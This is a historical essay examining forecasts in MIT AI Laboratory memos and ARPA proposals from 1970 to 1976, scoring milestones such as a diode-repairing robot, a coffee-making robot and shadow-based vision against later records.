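Some of the laboratory's other programs did handle curved surfaces. Berthold Horn's program recovered the shape of a sphere from its shading in a single picture. It solved differential equations to reconstruct the surface, assuming that the sphere was uniform in color and that the light came from a compact source. Lawrence Krakauer was working on scenes such as a bowl of fruit. His program started from the brightest spots, whose form often showed whether a surface was dull or shiny. If a band of light joined two bright spots, they probably belonged to the same piece of fruit. Minsky and Papert described both projects in AI Memo 200, so the 1973 sentence means that this work was still not part of the main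 system three years later, not that nobody at the laboratory had worked on curves.

The popular story is therefore wrong about who wrote the plan, how many people worked on it and what they were trying to build, but right that the group badly underestimated the problem. Nilsson largely agrees. He credits the project to Papert, says it was much harder than Papert expected, and counts it a success only in that it began sustained vision research at MIT.

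AI Memo 200 contains a forecast about vision. In the 1967–68 report attached to the memo, Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected to give a demonstration "some time in 1969" in which a computer would be shown a structure made of children's blocks and build a copy. Winston, Horn, Thomas Binford and Eugene Freuder developed a similar system, which looked at an arrangement of blocks, worked out how to take it apart, and then used a robot arm to do so and put it back together. According to Nilsson, the system needed precise lighting and carefully made blocks, and it was demonstrated in December 1970, about a year late.

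## Forecasts: the proposals to ARPA

Anyone can check a forecast that names an event, a deadline and a test of success. Minsky and Papert's forecast about copying a structure of children's blocks had all three, so we can say it came true about a year late. Most statements about the future are less specific. In *Mini-Robot Proposal to ARPA*, Minsky wrote that increasingly sophisticated automation would become practical during the next decade. That has a deadline but no test, since some kind of automation becomes more sophisticated in most decades.

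The laboratory's funding proposals to ARPA are the best place to look for checkable forecasts. It issued several of them as AI Memos between 1970 and 1976. The early ones contain few dates, but in 1973 the laboratory began to include tests and deadlines.

### From caution to confidence

In AI Memo 185, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (December 1970), Minsky and Papert gave a cautious account of AI's abilities. They wrote that AI techniques were already quite advanced by human standards on puzzles, games and other problems cut off from the rest of reality. But on tasks that required some understanding of space, time, economics or people's desires, programs could "hardly approach the competence of a small child".

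They also printed a long SHRDLU dialogue and warned ARPA about the program's limits, much as they later did in AI Memo 252. SHRDLU could not even discuss how the faces and edges of its blocks were related. They wanted a vision system that could analyze a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones, but they gave no date and said that current systems were not ready for it.

A month earlier, the journalist Brad Darrach had quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky maintained that Darrach had misquoted him. AI Memo 185 lends some support to his denial, although he may have been bolder with a reporter than in a proposal to ARPA.

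The tone changed the next year, when Minsky and Papert (1971) reported in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* (AI Memo 245) that a new style of programming had "almost explosively spread" through the laboratory. They had some evidence for their excitement. Ira Goldstein, a graduate student, had taken a few days to write a geometry program much like Gelernter's, using the PLANNER language. He could then easily extend it to proofs that needed extra constructions, which Gelernter had failed to do after working on it for a long time. Minsky and Papert thought that programs like this might finally end the computer's reputation for "slavish dullness". They still gave no dates for success, and they warned that other centers had declined after an apparently successful experiment because nobody there had understood why it worked.

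In AI Memo 284, dated June 1973, Minsky and Papert admitted that their earlier proposals had not given a clear picture of the actual projects. They now defined the work by milestones, each describing a demonstration that would count as success. They declined to give a date for each milestone, but wrote that they would be "surprised if any of them took as much as three years".

Taken literally, this is a very strong claim, because it covers all of the roughly ten milestones together. If Minsky and Papert had been 90% sure of each milestone, and the milestones had been independent, the chance of reaching all ten in time would have been 0.9^10, or about 35%. To be surprised by a single failure, they would have needed to be about 99% sure of each. But the milestones were not independent, since they shared many parts, and Minsky and Papert probably did not mean the sentence so precisely, so it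 is fairer to score each milestone separately.

### What would have counted as success

The main milestone was for a computer with a camera and a mechanical hand to repair a circuit board. A user would tell it that the board seemed to have a faulty diode, "Probably the third in the row on the left", and ask it to check the part and replace it if necessary. Minsky and Papert set three conditions. The computer could not have a diagram or any other prior knowledge of the board. It had to see the board by ordinary vision, without special marks. The user had to be free to give the order in any English that a "not particularly smart" human technician would find clear.

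The wording of the order makes the test harder than it looks. "I think" and "probably" signal that the user may be wrong, so the computer has to treat the order as a suggestion to investigate. It has to connect "third in the row" with something in the picture, test the diode, and leave it alone if it works. Minsky and Papert nevertheless wrote that they were "firmly committed" to this milestone and sure that it was within the state of the art.

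The other milestones included:

- a vision system that could see badly lit scenes with the help of their shadows, instead of in spite of them
- a hand and camera that could make a cup of instant coffee
- a program that could describe in words what a cartoon or a sketch with stick figures showed
- a version of SHRDLU that a user could extend by explaining the extension to it in English.

They wrote that passing English commands through SHRDLU to operate the vision system might impress outsiders but was "really quite easy". The significant step would be for the vision program to use advice, such as a suggestion to look more carefully in the shadow of a particular cube.

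Their confidence came partly from their view that intelligence was a large collection of interacting parts. They did not expect to find one powerful principle behind it, as Newton's laws lie behind the orbits of the planets. They asked whether a machine would need tens, hundreds or millions of these parts, and their informal answer was fewer than the number of subsystems in an Apollo mission. They also believed that the laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of them. Nobody can check these claims, because there is no agreed list of the parts, but they help to explain the three years. If the list was finite and already partly covered, the rest could look like a big engineering project, like the one that had just put people on the moon.

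### When the three years began

The date on AI Memo 284 would put the deadline in June 1976, but the text is older than the memo. DSpace also holds Minsky's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I.*, whose abstract opens with the same words, so the June memo may be a reissue or revision of a proposal already sent to ARPA.

Two other memos narrow the range. In January, *Proposal to ARPA for Continuation of Micro-Automation Development* (Minsky and Papert, 1973, AI Memo 274) referred to a main ARPA proposal that covered the rest of the laboratory's work. AI Memo 284 fits that description and refers in turn to a proposal for extending the robot project. In September, AI Memo 299 described the previous proposal as "barely six months" old, which points to about March. The three years therefore probably ran from early 1973 to early 1976. The scoring below allows until June 1976, to give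 the forecast the benefit of the doubt.

### The faulty diode

The clearest evidence about the diode comes from the laboratory's own revised schedule. The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Intelligent Automata and Micro-Automation* (1973), which is AI Memo 299, gives dates for a project called the Physical Electronic Repairman. They include:

| Due | Planned results |
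|---|---|
| July 1974 | Analyze printed circuit layouts by sight; recognize electronic components |
| December 1974 | Inspect solder joints mechanically; place test probes; pour liquids under visual control |
| December 1975 | Diagnose a simple malfunction; physically replace defective components |
| December 1977 | Connect the system to a natural-language program; match a component to a verbal description; assemble a whole kit |

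The earlier test required that the order be given in English, but the laboratory now did not expect to connect the robot to language until December 1977, 18 months after the latest possible end of the three-year period. Within about six months, the laboratory had stopped expecting to meet Minsky and Papert's forecast for the milestone they were surest of.

The reason may be that different people wrote the schedule. The section on the repairman drew on drafts by Winston and Horn, who were responsible for building it. The introduction to AI Memo 299 also hedges the dates for all seven projects, saying that the laboratory had "tried to be realistic" but that some of the work might take longer.

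*Finding Components on a Circuit Board* (Lozano-Perez, 1973) described programs that recognized resistors. A month later, *Tracking Wires on Printed Circuit Boards* (Finin, 1973) described programs that traced the plated wires on the back of a board and located the solder pads. Together they completed a good part of the work due in July 1974, nine months early. But resistors are only one kind of component, and Lozano-Perez had written a bachelor's thesis on the subject by June 1973, so the forecast partly covered work that was already done.

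Other pieces followed, according to the abstracts in MIT CSAIL's listing. In December 1974 Sussman and Allen Brown examined ways to find the faulty component in a radio circuit (AI Memo 319). In January 1975 Horn described a working program that found the position and orientation of silicon chips (AI Memo 323). In March Sussman and Stallman presented EL, a program that analyzed circuits and could explain its conclusions (AI Memo 328).

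None of these is a robot that replaces a diode, and the abstracts of AI Memos 311 to 337, most of which date from November 1974 to August 1975, don't mention one. In June 1975 Winston was still proposing research on applications of machine vision and manipulation, alongside large databases, basic studies and a computer designed to run Lisp.

For the full test, with an order in free English, "not achieved" is very probably right, because the laboratory had moved the language work past the deadline. For the physical job alone, the fair verdict is "no record found". AI Memo 274 describes a simpler scenario in which a user asks for a bad diode to be replaced and the robot does the rest in seven steps: find the part, clip its leads, melt the solder and pull the leads out, check that the holes are clear, insert the new part, solder it in, and inspect the joints. Someone may have got this working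 in late 1975 and shown it only to visitors. It would still not have passed the 1973 test, because the user had already decided that the diode was bad.

### Coffee, shadows and SHRDLU

AI Memo 284 includes an excerpt from a proposal by R. Woodham that specifies the coffee milestone. Woodham imagined a table with several cups, a coffee pot, sugar cubes, a pitcher of cream and a spoon, in no particular arrangement. A person would ask for coffee in any standard form, such as black or with double cream. The robot would make a plan, pour the coffee, add what was needed and stir, and the person would pick up the cup and say thank you.

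Woodham chose the task because a liquid changes continuously, unlike blocks, which stay where a program puts them. The robot would have to watch the dark edge of the coffee rise in the cup, and avoid pouring into a cup that was full or had fallen over. He argued that these skills would carry over to industry, because watching the level rise was like aligning two edges in an assembly job, and stirring was like tightening a nut. He thought the existing vision system could "easily be modified" to handle the objects, and planned to use cups and pots with flat sides in the meantime.

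AI Memo 299 scheduled the pouring for December 1974, well inside the three years. The same run of abstracts from 1974 and 1975 contains no mention of a coffee-making robot, so the verdict is again "no record found". This is weaker evidence of failure than for the diode, because nobody at the laboratory is known to have postponed the task. A historian trying to settle the question could start with Winston's *New Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the two years to September 1974 that covers vision and "productivity technology".

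The shadow milestone, which Minsky and Papert expected in the "very near future", came closest to success. David Waltz had shown in his thesis that the geometry of blocks puts surprisingly strong constraints on what each line in a drawing can be, so a program could often label a line directly as a convex edge, a concave edge, a crack or a shadow. By September 1973 the laboratory reported that its computer could interpret "some moderately complicated shadow situations". Whether that met the milestone depends on what Minsky and Papert meant by "highly shadowed and badly illuminated scenes". They gave no sample picture or success rate, so the only fair score is "partly achieved".

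There is less to say about extending SHRDLU in English, which Minsky and Papert considered the hardest of the language goals. The outline of the language work for 1974 and 1975 in AI Memo 299 puts theories of syntax and a new language for describing it first, and leaves SHRDLU out. (The outline does list "Frames" as a topic, nine months before AI Memo 306, which supports the 1973 date that Dreyfus and Dreyfus gave for the idea.)

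AI Memo 284 also contains a more modest forecast, that the laboratory would finish turning SHRDLU into a documented system during the year, with a manual for people who knew little about its details. This seems to conflict with Winograd's recollection that he never tried to make a program he could hand to a stranger. They may both be true, since a manual and debugging aids would help another researcher modify SHRDLU without making it better at understanding that researcher's English.

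Half a century later, robots have come much closer to making the coffee than to replacing the diode. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robot had made espresso drinks for hours. Current AI models can understand the diode order and find the third part in a row in a photograph. The hard part now is the manual work, such as pulling a lead out of melted solder and feeding a new one through a small hole. No robot seems to have done the whole repair, on an unfamiliar board and from a spoken order, in a comparable public demonstration.

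### The effect of funding

People write proposals to get money, so Minsky and Papert may have told ARPA what it wanted to hear. If they did, the three-year figure is evidence about ARPA rather than about what they believed.

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct link to a military function. Minsky and Papert did not mention it in AI Memo 284, but it would have given them a reason to write more about practical results than before. Some of AI Memo 274 reads like salesmanship. In it, Minsky and Papert suggested that the command to replace a resistor "would generalize" to removing an engine and grinding its valves, or to chipping the bad paint off a ship and repainting it.

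But AI Memo 185 also asked ARPA for money, and in it the same two men compared their programs with a small child and warned ARPA not to be misled by their best demonstration. The need for funding can't by itself explain why they were cautious in 1970 and confident in 1973. SHRDLU and the new programming style probably did change their minds.

ARPA could not hold the laboratory to its undated forecast about the ship. Exaggerating a milestone with stated conditions was riskier, because ARPA could check it, and the laboratory would be asking for more money long before the three years were up. Minsky and Papert also ruled out an easy demonstration that would have looked good to outsiders, which suggests that impressing people was not their only aim.

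It is less clear how far the milestones bound the laboratory. When it moved the language work to December 1977, it said that it could now specify its milestones "more precisely" and did not mention that one of them had slipped. If ARPA objected, the evidence would be in its own files, not in the memos. The three-year forecast is best read as the optimistic end of what Minsky and Papert believed, and the dates in AI Memo 299 as closer to what the people doing the work expected.

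### Comparison with collections of predictions

Most research on early AI optimism uses public predictions. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Such a collection can reveal a habit shared by many people over decades, which one laboratory's memos cannot. But it consists of predictions that someone thought worth printing, and those are likely to be the bold ones. Many also leave "human-level" so vague that readers could disagree about whether a machine had reached it.

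A survey avoids the first problem by asking everyone in a group the same question. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field in 1972 and published the results in 1973. Most of them expected human-level machines to take at least 20 years, and many said 50 or more. These forecasts were far more cautious than the famous quotations from the period. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) and concluded that hype did peak between 1956 and about 1973, but that people often exaggerate it.

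Unlike the collections and the survey, the proposals contain forecasts of small, near-term events and describe how to test them. AI Memo 284 was written at almost the same time as the responses to Michie's survey, and the two do not contradict each other. A researcher could consistently believe that human-level AI was 50 years away and that a robot would be replacing diodes in three years. The three-year forecast failed, on a task the forecasters had chosen because they were sure of it. Someone who looked only at predictions of human-level AI would miss this optimism about near-term tasks.
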